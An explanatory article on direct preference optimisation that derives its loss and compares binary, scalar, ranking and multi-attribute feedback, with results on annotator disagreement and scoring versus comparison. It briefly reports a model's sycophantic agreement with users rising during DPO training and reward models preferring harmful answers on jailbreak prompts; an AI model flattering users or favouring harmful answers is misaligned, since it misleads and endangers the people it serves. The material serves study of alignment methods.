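# Multi-attribute, scalar and ranking feedback in direct preference optimisation

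## What does direct preference optimisation learn from a label?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A person or another language model compares two responses to a prompt and marks one as better. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response make up a preference pair, and a training set may contain a few hundred thousand pairs. DPO adjusts the model so that the chosen response in each pair becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

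Most responses are better than the alternative in some ways and worse in others. One may be correct but hard to follow and the other clear but wrong, yet the annotator has to choose between them. Researchers have studied whether a model would turn out better if its developers also recorded how much better one response was, ranked several responses, or judged each quality separately. The answer depends on what DPO does with the single choice, which a short derivation can show.

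Before DPO, developers mostly trained on preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained a separate reward model to give each response a numerical score, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, showed that a single training step could replace both. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that RLHF requires holding four models in memory at once, while DPO requires two.

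### From a choice to a loss

Both methods start from an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y). The chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B then depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

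The function σ is the logistic curve. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

Developers want responses with high reward, but a model that pursues reward without restraint tends to drift into strange text that happens to score well. They therefore penalise it for departing from a reference model, a fixed starting point that is usually the same model after it has learned to imitate example responses. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π_ref(y | x) for the reference model's. The aim is to maximise

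average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] over the responses that the model in training produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence, and the original paper uses 0.1 as its default.

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution over responses,

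π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. For a single prompt, a little algebra turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

Training does not change the first term. The second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the best model. Its probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by an exponential of the reward.

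Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible text. DPO gets round this by running the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term β log Z(x) is identical for both responses, and it cancels. What remains is to put the model in training in the place of π_opt and take the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss for the pair is

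loss = −log σ( β log[ π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x) ] − β log[ π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x) ] )

The quantity β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] is the implicit reward of a response. It serves as the reward model's score and is computed directly from the language model's own probabilities. The derivation of the loss assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the model is flexible enough to represent the best solution for any bounded reward. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the flexibility assumption standard and notes that the derivation requires it.

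### One pair in numbers

Suppose the prompt is "Why is summer warmer than winter?" Response A is "Axial tilt increases solar elevation and day length in the hemisphere inclined towards the Sun." Response B is "The Earth travels round the Sun once a year. In summer it comes closer to the Sun, so we get more heat." The annotator chooses A, which is correct but hard to read, over B, which is easy to read but has a false second sentence.

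At the start of training, the model and the reference model are the same, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. For example, the reference model might give A a log probability of −42 and B one of −38, while the model, after some training, gives them −40 and −41. The log ratios are then 2 for A and −3 for B. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, their difference is 0.5, and the loss is 0.47. Although the loss has fallen by only 0.22, the odds of A against B have grown by a factor of e^5, about 148.

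Each gradient step on the loss pushes the log probability of A up and that of B down, with a strength of β · σ(−d), where d is the implicit reward difference. The factor σ(−d) is the probability that the model's implicit rewards currently assign to the wrong choice.

| Implicit reward difference | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Weight σ(−d) on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
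| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Pairs that the model gets wrong therefore have the most influence on training, and a pair's influence shrinks as the model learns to get it right. The weight never reaches zero, because widening the gap always lowers the loss, however large the gap already is.

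The annotator's label is a single bit that determines which response's log ratio is subtracted from the other's. An annotator who finds A slightly better than B and one who finds it far better produce the same label, loss and update. Repeated labels for the same pair would recover some of the lost information. If 70 of 100 annotators chose A, the opposing updates would balance at a difference of about 0.85, where σ equals 0.70. But preference datasets typically hold one label per pair, so the final gap depends on β, the length of training and what the model learns from similar pairs. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a well-known variant, keeps the loss from widening the gap indefinitely by giving the gap in log ratios a fixed target of 1/(2β). With β at 0.1, the target is 5 for every pair, however strong the preference.

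The label also doesn't show how good either response is. Viano and colleagues point out that two responses in a pair may both be good, both be bad, or be one of each. It would make sense to imitate both in the first case and unlearn both in the second, but the training algorithm can't distinguish between these cases. For example, if the trained model's log probabilities had been −44 for A and −45 for B, the log ratios would have been −2 and −7. The gap would still have been 5 and the loss would still have been 0.47, but the model would have become less likely to give the correct answer than before training. Researchers have observed this in practice and call it likelihood displacement.

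A label also doesn't record why one response was preferred. The model can therefore lower its loss by learning any consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses, intended or not. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found in *Olmo 3*, a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, that their chosen responses were longer than their rejected ones and that models trained on such data grew wordier. For conversational prompts, they then kept only pairs of responses whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Less visible differences may go unnoticed. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during the DPO stage.

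### What else an annotator could record

An annotator could record the same judgement about summer and winter in several ways. The figures below are invented, and the ranking includes a third response, C, which is both correct and clear.

| Form of feedback | What the annotator might record |
|---|---|
| Binary choice | A is better than B |
| Ranking | C, then A, then B |
| Scalar score, out of 10 | A: 6, B: 4 |
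| Preference strength | A is slightly better |
| Attribute scores, out of 5 | Correctness: A 5, B 1. Clarity: A 2, B 5 |
| Sentence-level scores for correctness, out of 5 | B, first sentence: 5. B, second sentence: 1 |

The choice, the ranking, the scalar score and the strength label are all judgements of the response as a whole. Only the attribute scores show that the annotator preferred B on one count, and only the sentence scores show where the fault is. Xiao and colleagues describe how, in long chains of reasoning, one mistaken step leads standard DPO to penalise the entire response, including the sound steps.

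Researchers who describe feedback as richer than a binary choice may mean that it covers more attributes, records strength of preference more finely, compares more responses per prompt, or labels smaller units of text. These properties are independent, so one dataset might score two responses on ten attributes while another ranks ten responses on overall quality alone, and there is no reason to expect the same benefit from both.

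Richer feedback is easy to convert into a simpler form. Scores imply a ranking, and a ranking of three responses implies three pairs. Much DPO data is made this way. Converting simpler feedback into a richer form requires collecting new labels. What a developer gains from richer feedback also depends on the training algorithm. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) sorts algorithms by whether each update uses a single response, a contrast between two, or a whole list. Standard DPO belongs to the second group. Using any information beyond which response was preferred requires a change to the loss or to the selection of pairs. Such changes exist for every form in the table, including losses over whole rankings. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of these ranking losses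 appeared at about the same time as DPO.

### How researchers measure the result

To test whether one kind of feedback works better than another, researchers train a model on each and compare the outputs. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so a strong language model usually judges the outputs instead. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports an early check of this practice, in which GPT-4 agreed with human judges on summaries of online posts about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

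AlpacaEval is the benchmark that comes up most often. The model under test and a fixed baseline model answer the same instructions, and a judge model picks the better answer each time. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Arena-Hard works the same way with harder prompts. Win rates against different opponents aren't comparable. Viano and colleagues, for example, report wins against the reference model from which training began, so their figures can't be compared with wins against AlpacaEval's usual baseline. Win rates also depend on the judge. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a Swiss family of open models, uses an openly available judge for AlpacaEval and warns that changing a benchmark's prescribed judge makes absolute scores incomparable with the public leaderboard.

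Judge models also tend to favour long answers, so a developer can raise a model's uncorrected win rate by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for this. As *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several variants of DPO, describes it, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. It then estimates what the verdicts would have been without the length difference. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.93 to 0.98.

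That is good agreement, but only on overall preference, since a length-controlled win rate aggregates holistic judgements. If a change in training made answers more accurate but less clear, the win rate might stay the same, so a researcher interested in separate attributes would need a separate test for each.

### Where developers use it

DPO remains a regular stage in the training of open models, usually after supervised fine-tuning and often alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Ettinger and colleagues place it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning; in their 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, it raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 21.8 to 43.3. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a similar stage with a modified loss. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes training on more than 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction following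 and safety, and finds preference learning most useful where people can tell better from worse but cannot list the criteria. In *Apertus 1.5*, DPO comes after reinforcement learning, and the larger model goes through it twice, first offline on a fixed set of pairs and then online, where the model writes new responses during training and a judge model sorts them into pairs. The smaller model has only the online pass, and a side experiment on it suggests that the origin of the responses matters a good deal. From the same starting point, offline DPO barely changed the score on a test of instruction following (80.2 before, 80.0 after), while online DPO raised it to 86.1.

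The label on each fixed pair in *Apertus 1.5* combines several judgements. A pool of 24 models wrote the responses, and a large judge model scored each one from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The developers averaged the four scores, then trained on the response with the highest average as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. This reduced the eight scores for each pair to one bit in the loss. The developers scored the attributes separately but did not optimise for them separately, so a benefit from separate scoring would not show that separate optimisation is worthwhile. For the online pass they kept only helpfulness, because the four scores were highly correlated. If that correlation reflects the responses, averaging discarded little information. It may instead arise because the judge's overall assessment of a response influenced all four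 scores, in which case the information was already missing before the scores were averaged.

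## When does one overall verdict lose information that matters?

*Apertus 1.5* averaged four scores into one, which lost information. That loss may or may not have harmed the model. The table below gives invented scores out of 5 for two new responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Clarity | Total with equal weights | Total with weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
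| A | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3.67 | 3.0 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.33 | 3.6 |

A wins if the three attributes count equally, and B wins if correctness has a weight of 0.6. If helpfulness and clarity split the remaining weight evenly, the verdict switches from A to B once the weight on correctness exceeds 3/7, or about 43%.

This pair is an attribute conflict, because helpfulness and clarity favour A while correctness favours B. No single score can match the order on both helpfulness and correctness, because it would have to put A above B and B above A. In *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) state this for any number of attributes and conclude that DPO's reliance on binary comparisons is a structural limitation. They note that conflicts are common in UltraFeedback, a large dataset that scores each response separately on several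 attributes.

A model only has to learn how often to give A and how often to give B. One number per response may be enough for that, even though it can't reproduce the order of A and B on every attribute.

### Why a fixed weighted sum is enough

Write r₁, …, r_K for the rewards on K attributes and w₁, …, w_K for the weight vector. A developer who cares about all the attributes, and who wants to stay close to the reference model, maximises

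w₁ · average(r₁) + … + w_K · average(r_K) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where each average runs over the responses that the model produces. A weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sum, so this is the same as maximising

average(R_w) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where R_w(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y)

That is the objective from which DPO starts, with R_w as the reward. It therefore has the same solution:

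π_w(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( R_w(x, y) / β ) / Z_w(x)

This formula uses only the weighted sum of the attribute scores. A developer who knows the weights and is sure they will never change can therefore keep just the totals without making the best achievable model any worse.

The result depends heavily on the weights. If the scores in the table serve as rewards and β is 0.1, equal weights multiply the reference model's odds of A against B by e^3.33, or about 28, while the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) divide those odds by e^6, or about 400.

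The argument applies to any fixed rule that turns a response's attribute scores into one number, not just weighted sums. For example, the rule could take the lowest score or subtract a large penalty when correctness falls below 3. The weights can also differ between prompts, because DPO only compares responses to the same prompt. Correctness can count for more in a medical question than in a request for a limerick, provided that the labels reflect this.

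The result assumes that the developer has the totals, but a binary choice shows only which total is higher. The argument also does not show how best to measure a total. An annotator who scores three attributes and lets a program add them up may produce a more accurate total than one who gives an overall score directly, but that benefit would come from separate measurement alone.

### When the weights are unknown or vary

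The sufficiency argument fails if the developer doesn't yet know the weights. Consider a second pair, in which C scores (4, 4, 3) and D scores (3, 3, 4). With equal weights the totals are again 3.67 and 3.33, so a dataset that holds only totals has identical entries for the two pairs. If the developer later raises the weight on correctness to 0.6, B wins the first pair, while C still beats D by 3.8 to 3.2. The developer can relabel both pairs immediately if the dataset kept the attribute scores, but otherwise can't tell which label to change and would have to pay for new judgements.

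Weights can also depend on circumstances that the scores don't capture. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) give a proof in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*. If each of two actions has the same attribute scores in two contexts, but a privacy rule applies in only one context and changes the right choice, a weighted sum of the scores alone orders the actions identically in both. It must therefore be wrong in one context, whatever the weights. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the problem disappears once the inputs include the relevant context. In DPO, the problem therefore arises only when the prompt omits relevant context, such as the user's profession.

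One overall verdict loses information when users weigh attributes differently. Two people may agree about which answer is more helpful and which is longer, but still prefer different answers because one of them values brevity. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* that a single reward then tends to follow the average user. They instead train a model that takes the weights on the attributes as part of its input.

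A developer may want the separate scores even when the weights never change, because a total is a poor guide to what needs fixing. An average of 3.67 could come from a model whose answers are mediocre in every respect or from one whose answers are charming but often wrong. Zhou and colleagues make the related point that annotators may prefer a response because it is more truthful, more cautious or simply shorter, and that a model trained on the preference alone can't learn when that reason no longer applies. They recommend recording the reason with the choice.

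### Annotators who apply different weights without saying so

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's judgement but is missing from the model's training data, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion they had in mind. Annotators who read the same instructions differently may in effect apply different weight vectors without the developer, or even the annotators themselves, noticing.

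To see what this does, the researchers used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had judged half of its pairs on helpfulness and honesty and the other half on harmlessness. Once the halves are merged, the data doesn't show which criterion a label reflects. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on the whole, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

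| Labels used for training | Jailbreak prompts on which the reward model preferred the harmful answer | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without saying which | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Any single score has to trade helpfulness against harmlessness at some rate. The merged model's rate was a problem because nobody chose it, and it came instead from the mix of pairs in the dataset.

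Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. The ranges were wider on the merged data, which suggests that developers could use the method to detect hidden context. Judging each response by the bottom of its range cut the share of harmful preferences to 20.3% in one version and 13.4% in another, but lowered agreement on helpfulness by about two points. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these reward models. They also note that a more direct remedy is to fit a separate model for each criterion and combine the two explicitly, which requires a record of which criterion produced each label.

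### What DPO learns from people who disagree

When annotators apply different weights to the same prompts, DPO still fits a single implicit reward to all of their choices. In an idealised setting, the order of those rewards follows an eighteenth-century voting rule, the Borda count. The Borda score of a response is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative:

Borda(y) = Σ_z D(z) · P(y over z)

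Here D(z) is the frequency with which response z appears in the comparisons, and P(y over z) is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to z. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the result for reward models, and Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues extended it to the implicit rewards of DPO in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025). The result assumes enough data to know P for every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each response any reward.

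The proof, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, present it, takes only a few lines. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry loss for one prompt is

L = − Σ_y Σ_z D(y) · D(z) · P(y over z) · log σ( r(y) − r(z) )

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero. Working it out gives

Σ_z D(z) · σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = Σ_z D(z) · P(y over z) = Borda(y)

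So the fitted rewards reproduce each response's overall win rate, but not necessarily its win rate against each opponent. Because σ is an increasing function, the left-hand side increases with r(y), so one response has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

If all annotators share one reward function, the Borda order is the same as the order of their rewards. An example from Shirali and colleagues shows how disagreement can change the order. Three equal-sized groups of annotators compare a short, a medium and a long summary, and each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

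| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for people who want detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for people who want brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for people who want a middle length | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Chance of beating one of the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda score. It beats the short summary 73% of the time in each of two groups and 5% of the time in the group that wants brevity, so its average win rate is just over 50%. Because the win probability follows a logistic curve, a reward gap of 3 moves it less than twice as far from 50% as a gap of 1 does, and strong preferences therefore count for less than they would in an average of rewards. With β at 0.1, DPO would raise the odds of the medium summary against the short one by about 14%, whereas maximising average reward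 would cut them by a factor of 28.

It is debatable whether this is a fault. Halpern and colleagues say Borda favours widely acceptable options, which critics regard as a bias towards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, but they also give a case where Borda does badly. Most customers of a college admissions chatbot are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns from its customers' feedback to stop mentioning the grant, which greatly harms the minority who need it.

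The rule's dependence on which responses are in the dataset is harder to defend. Another example from Shirali and colleagues has two groups of users and three responses. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, although nobody's opinion has changed. More data would not help, since the result already assumes unlimited data. Language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the mix of responses in a real dataset depends partly on chance in sampling.

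Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda order matches the order of average rewards if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under a mild condition on that distribution. Disagreement therefore doesn't distort the ranking when it amounts to evenly spread noise, but it can when some responses matter far more to some people than to others.

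Actual training departs from the theorem's assumptions, sometimes for the worse. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which discards the size of the majority. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted rewards then rank responses by the number of these votes they win. Training also can't set each reward independently, because the same parameters determine all of them. The survey describes a proof that a reward model restricted to a linear function of fixed features can rank B above A even when every annotator prefers A.

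### How much can comparisons alone cost?

The summaries example shows that the order can be wrong, but not how much worse off people might be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with distortion, a concept from voting theory. They divide the highest average utility that any permitted model could give its users by the average utility that the trained model gives them. A training method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half the average utility they could have had.

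To prove that some loss is unavoidable, they construct a case that is easy to put into numbers. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with utility differences multiplied by 5, so that someone with the largest possible preference follows it 99% of the time. About 20% of people give one response, X, a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The other 80% give X 0 and every other response 0.1.

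X then beats each rival in 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38 of comparisons, or about half. The rivals also tie with each other, so every comparison is about equally likely to go either way, and a developer can find X only by luck. Yet X gives people an average utility of 0.20, while its rivals give 0.08. With many responses to choose from, the developer will probably pick a rival, which lowers average utility by a factor of about 2.5.

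In general, if s is the number that multiplies the utility differences, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when each person supplies one comparison, however many people take part. The bound is 1.08 for s = 1, 2.53 for s = 5 and 5.0 for s = 10. It grows with s because people who choose more consistently reveal less about how strongly they feel.

DPO can do worse than this minimum. In the analysis by Gölz and colleagues, DPO is equivalent to RLHF, whose distortion is at least about s when s is large, which is twice the minimum. When the model must also stay close to a reference model, the distortion can grow exponentially with s. The fitted rewards are most accurate for the comparisons that occur most often. If most comparisons involve a response that the reference model hardly ever gives, the rewards may be inaccurate for the responses that the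 reference model usually gives. Developers risk some mismatch of this kind whenever they train on responses that other models wrote, as in the offline pass of *Apertus 1.5*.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It drops the single reward and looks for a model whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted model.

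These figures are worst cases over populations designed to be difficult, and real losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured some real losses using people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. They divided the respondents into groups and looked at whichever group fared worst. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for that group, compared with 1.08 for a method that took account of group membership, a gap that is worth closing but far from exponential.

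### Preferences that no score can represent

Even a single annotator's preferences may not fit any set of rewards. Suppose an annotator prefers whichever response is better on more attributes, and the scores for helpfulness, correctness and clarity are (3, 2, 1) for P, (1, 3, 2) for Q and (2, 1, 3) for R. Then Q beats P on two attributes, P beats R on two, and R beats Q on two. No set of rewards can put Q above P, P above R and R above Q. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts that each response in a pair is equally likely to be preferred, although the annotator always prefers the same one.

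Majority votes can produce the same pattern, called a Condorcet cycle, even when each voter is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if there is no such cycle. They also show that, if at least three annotators rank the responses according to a standard model of random choice, the probability of a cycle approaches one very quickly as the number of responses grows. But the cycle may involve only responses that no sensible model would give.

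The better guide is how much prediction improves when a model can represent cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, built a preference model that adds a cyclic term to the usual difference of rewards:

score(y, z) = r(y) − r(z) + c(y, z), where c(y, z) = −c(z, y)

On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, it consistently beat standard preference models, but the highlighted gain is only 1.23%, for a version built on a small Gemma model with two billion parameters. The improvement was especially clear on the section that tests ties, which are different from cycles. The plain reward difference seems to capture most of what this benchmark measures, so cycles look like a smaller practical problem than disagreement about weights.

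### Someone has to settle the trade-off

A defender of the single score can reply that a deployed model must resolve these conflicts somehow, because it gives the user one response rather than a separate response for each attribute. Under DPO, any model that assigns some probability to every response the reference model could give is optimal for its own implicit reward. So even if a developer refuses to combine the attributes into one score, the released model will behave as if they had been combined.

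Shirali and colleagues partly support this view. They argue that one model for everybody is sometimes better than personalisation, for example where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. They also show that, under weak conditions, a weighted sum (plus a constant) is the only way to combine people's rewards that gives the same answer for every set of rewards consistent with the data. Equal weights are the natural choice.

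The reply is correct about deployment, but it doesn't justify combining the judgements into one verdict when they are collected, because nobody can recover attribute scores from a total. Training on holistic choices also applies a Borda count over whichever annotators and responses happened to be in the dataset, rather than the trade-off the developer would have picked.

Choosing the trade-off deliberately requires extra information, and DPO can't always make good use of it. No method can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons alone. Shirali and colleagues find that knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person allows a partial correction to the DPO loss. If every type of user labels every pair, they can construct a loss that leads to the right model given enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no direct loss of this kind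 can use the remaining pairs and still lead to the right model. A developer who wants to learn from the disagreements has to train a separate reward model for each type of user and average them, although DPO was designed to avoid reward models.

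## Should annotators score responses or rank them?

Even when annotators agree about what makes an answer good, a developer has to decide whether to have them give each response an overall score, perhaps from 1 to 7, or compare responses and say which is better. Many researchers consider comparison easier. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) gives the example of a poem in the style of Shakespeare about roses and a lake. It is hard to say whether such a poem deserves a 4 or a 5, but most people could pick the better of two.

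One advantage of scoring is that it can take fewer judgements. Five responses need five scores but form ten pairs. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, partly because they asked for every comparison twice, with the responses in both orders. A score also gives some idea of whether a response is good at all.

The main weakness of scores is that they often tie. About 80% of the responses in this study scored above the middle of the scale. Human annotators gave both responses the same score in 41% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 57%. Standard DPO can't use a tied pair, because neither response is the chosen one. Liu, Fang and colleagues describe two variants of DPO that model ties in their survey.

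Rankings have the opposite weakness, because they don't record how much better one response is than another. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin et al., 2024) compares two lists of responses, one with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both lists give the same ranking, although the order of the second could easily be due to chance.

Social scientists faced this choice decades ago. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1985 study of survey methods which found that ratings and rankings measured overall preference about equally well but captured different aspects of it. A 2000 study found that forced rankings separated the options more clearly than ratings did.

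### The same pairs, scored and compared

Wang and colleagues wanted to compare scores and rankings on identical prompts and responses, which earlier public datasets didn't allow. For each prompt, annotators scored two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other attributes. They then rated one response slightly better, better or much better than the other and explained why in writing. They could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't declare a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs.

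For each pair, the researchers kept the three most similar judgements, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three judgements were far apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, rose from 0.49 to 0.88, though discarding the judgements that disagree is bound to raise it somewhat.

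Preferences correlated at 0.90 with differences in helpfulness scores. When two responses had equal helpfulness scores, annotators still agreed on a winner in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparison detects finer differences than a five-point score. That is plausible, but the winner may instead have been better on one of the other four attributes. The guidelines also told annotators to prefer the shorter response if two were otherwise equal, so some of the agreement may come from following this rule.

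The researchers then trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model picks the better of two responses.

| Labels used for training | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by preference strength | 92.7 |
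| Scores on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness scores only | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness scores, then comparisons (winner only) | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then pairs derived from the scores | 92.9 |
| Helpfulness scores, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

On RewardBench, models trained on helpfulness scores beat those trained on plain comparisons by 1.5 points, but the gap shrinks to 0.3 when training also uses the strength of each preference. The smaller gap means little, because sampling error alone is about half a point and the researchers chose each model's best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmark. They conclude that the choice between scores and comparisons matters less than whether training uses everything the annotator recorded.

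Results from models trained on both formats suggest that annotators' direct comparisons also contain information that their scores lack. Training the helpfulness model further on strength-weighted comparisons raised accuracy to 93.7%, while training it further on pairs derived from the scores had no benefit. The order of training mattered too, since a model trained on comparisons first and helpfulness scores second reached only 92.2%.

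The written explanations were less useful. Zhou, Chen and He recommend recording the reason for each choice. On this dataset, however, a model that learned to write a justification and then name the winner reached 88.1%, while a model of the same kind that learned only to name the winner reached 90.0%. Wang and colleagues caution that the dataset was small and that annotators wrote in whatever form they liked, so a more structured record of reasons might work better.

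### From reward models to DPO

Wang and colleagues also ran DPO twice, once on the direct comparisons and once on pairs derived from differences in helpfulness scores, using the same search over training settings both times. The table includes scores on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates answers from 1 to 10, and results from two reinforcement learning runs, with PPO and REINFORCE.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
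|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO on pairs derived from scores | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| DPO on direct comparisons | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 |

Direct comparisons did better than derived pairs on all three benchmarks, and by nearly eight points on AlpacaEval. The derived pairs left the model worse than it started on two of the three. This is the most relevant evidence for a developer who plans to use DPO, and it favours asking annotators to compare responses. The format may not explain the whole gap, however, because filtering the comparisons also mattered. Relaxing the filter lowered the reward model's accuracy from 93.7% to 92.3%.

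The training algorithm can matter more than the feedback format. REINFORCE improved the model far more than DPO did on either set of pairs, but it took four times as much compute. It used the researchers' best reward model, which had learned from both scores and comparisons, and updated the model on responses it generated during training.

### How often the two formats disagree

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the same people scored and compared each pair of responses in one sitting, which probably made their answers more consistent. Bansal and colleagues instead gave the two tasks to separate groups of 13 people, and the scorers judged each response on its own. The table shows how well the verdicts from the two tasks agreed on 500 pairs judged by people and 42,000 judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

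| Scores and comparisons | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27% | 14% |
| Both tied | 13% | 28% |
| Scores tied, comparison gave a winner | 28% | 30% |
| Scores gave a winner, comparison tied | 18% | 19% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that scores and rankings disagree about 60% of the time. Most of these disagreements are mild, with a tie in one format and a winner in the other. But when both formats gave a winner, the winners differed in 34% of pairs for people and 38% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

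Some of this is noise. When four people compared the same pair, the fourth agreed with the majority of the other three only 63% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one side called a tie. The researchers also had annotators score two responses side by side, and the winners implied by those scores differed from the winners implied by separate scores in 58% of 500 comparisons. Annotators gave scores both times, so this mismatch can't come from the difference between scoring and choosing. It may come from seeing the other response, or from noise.

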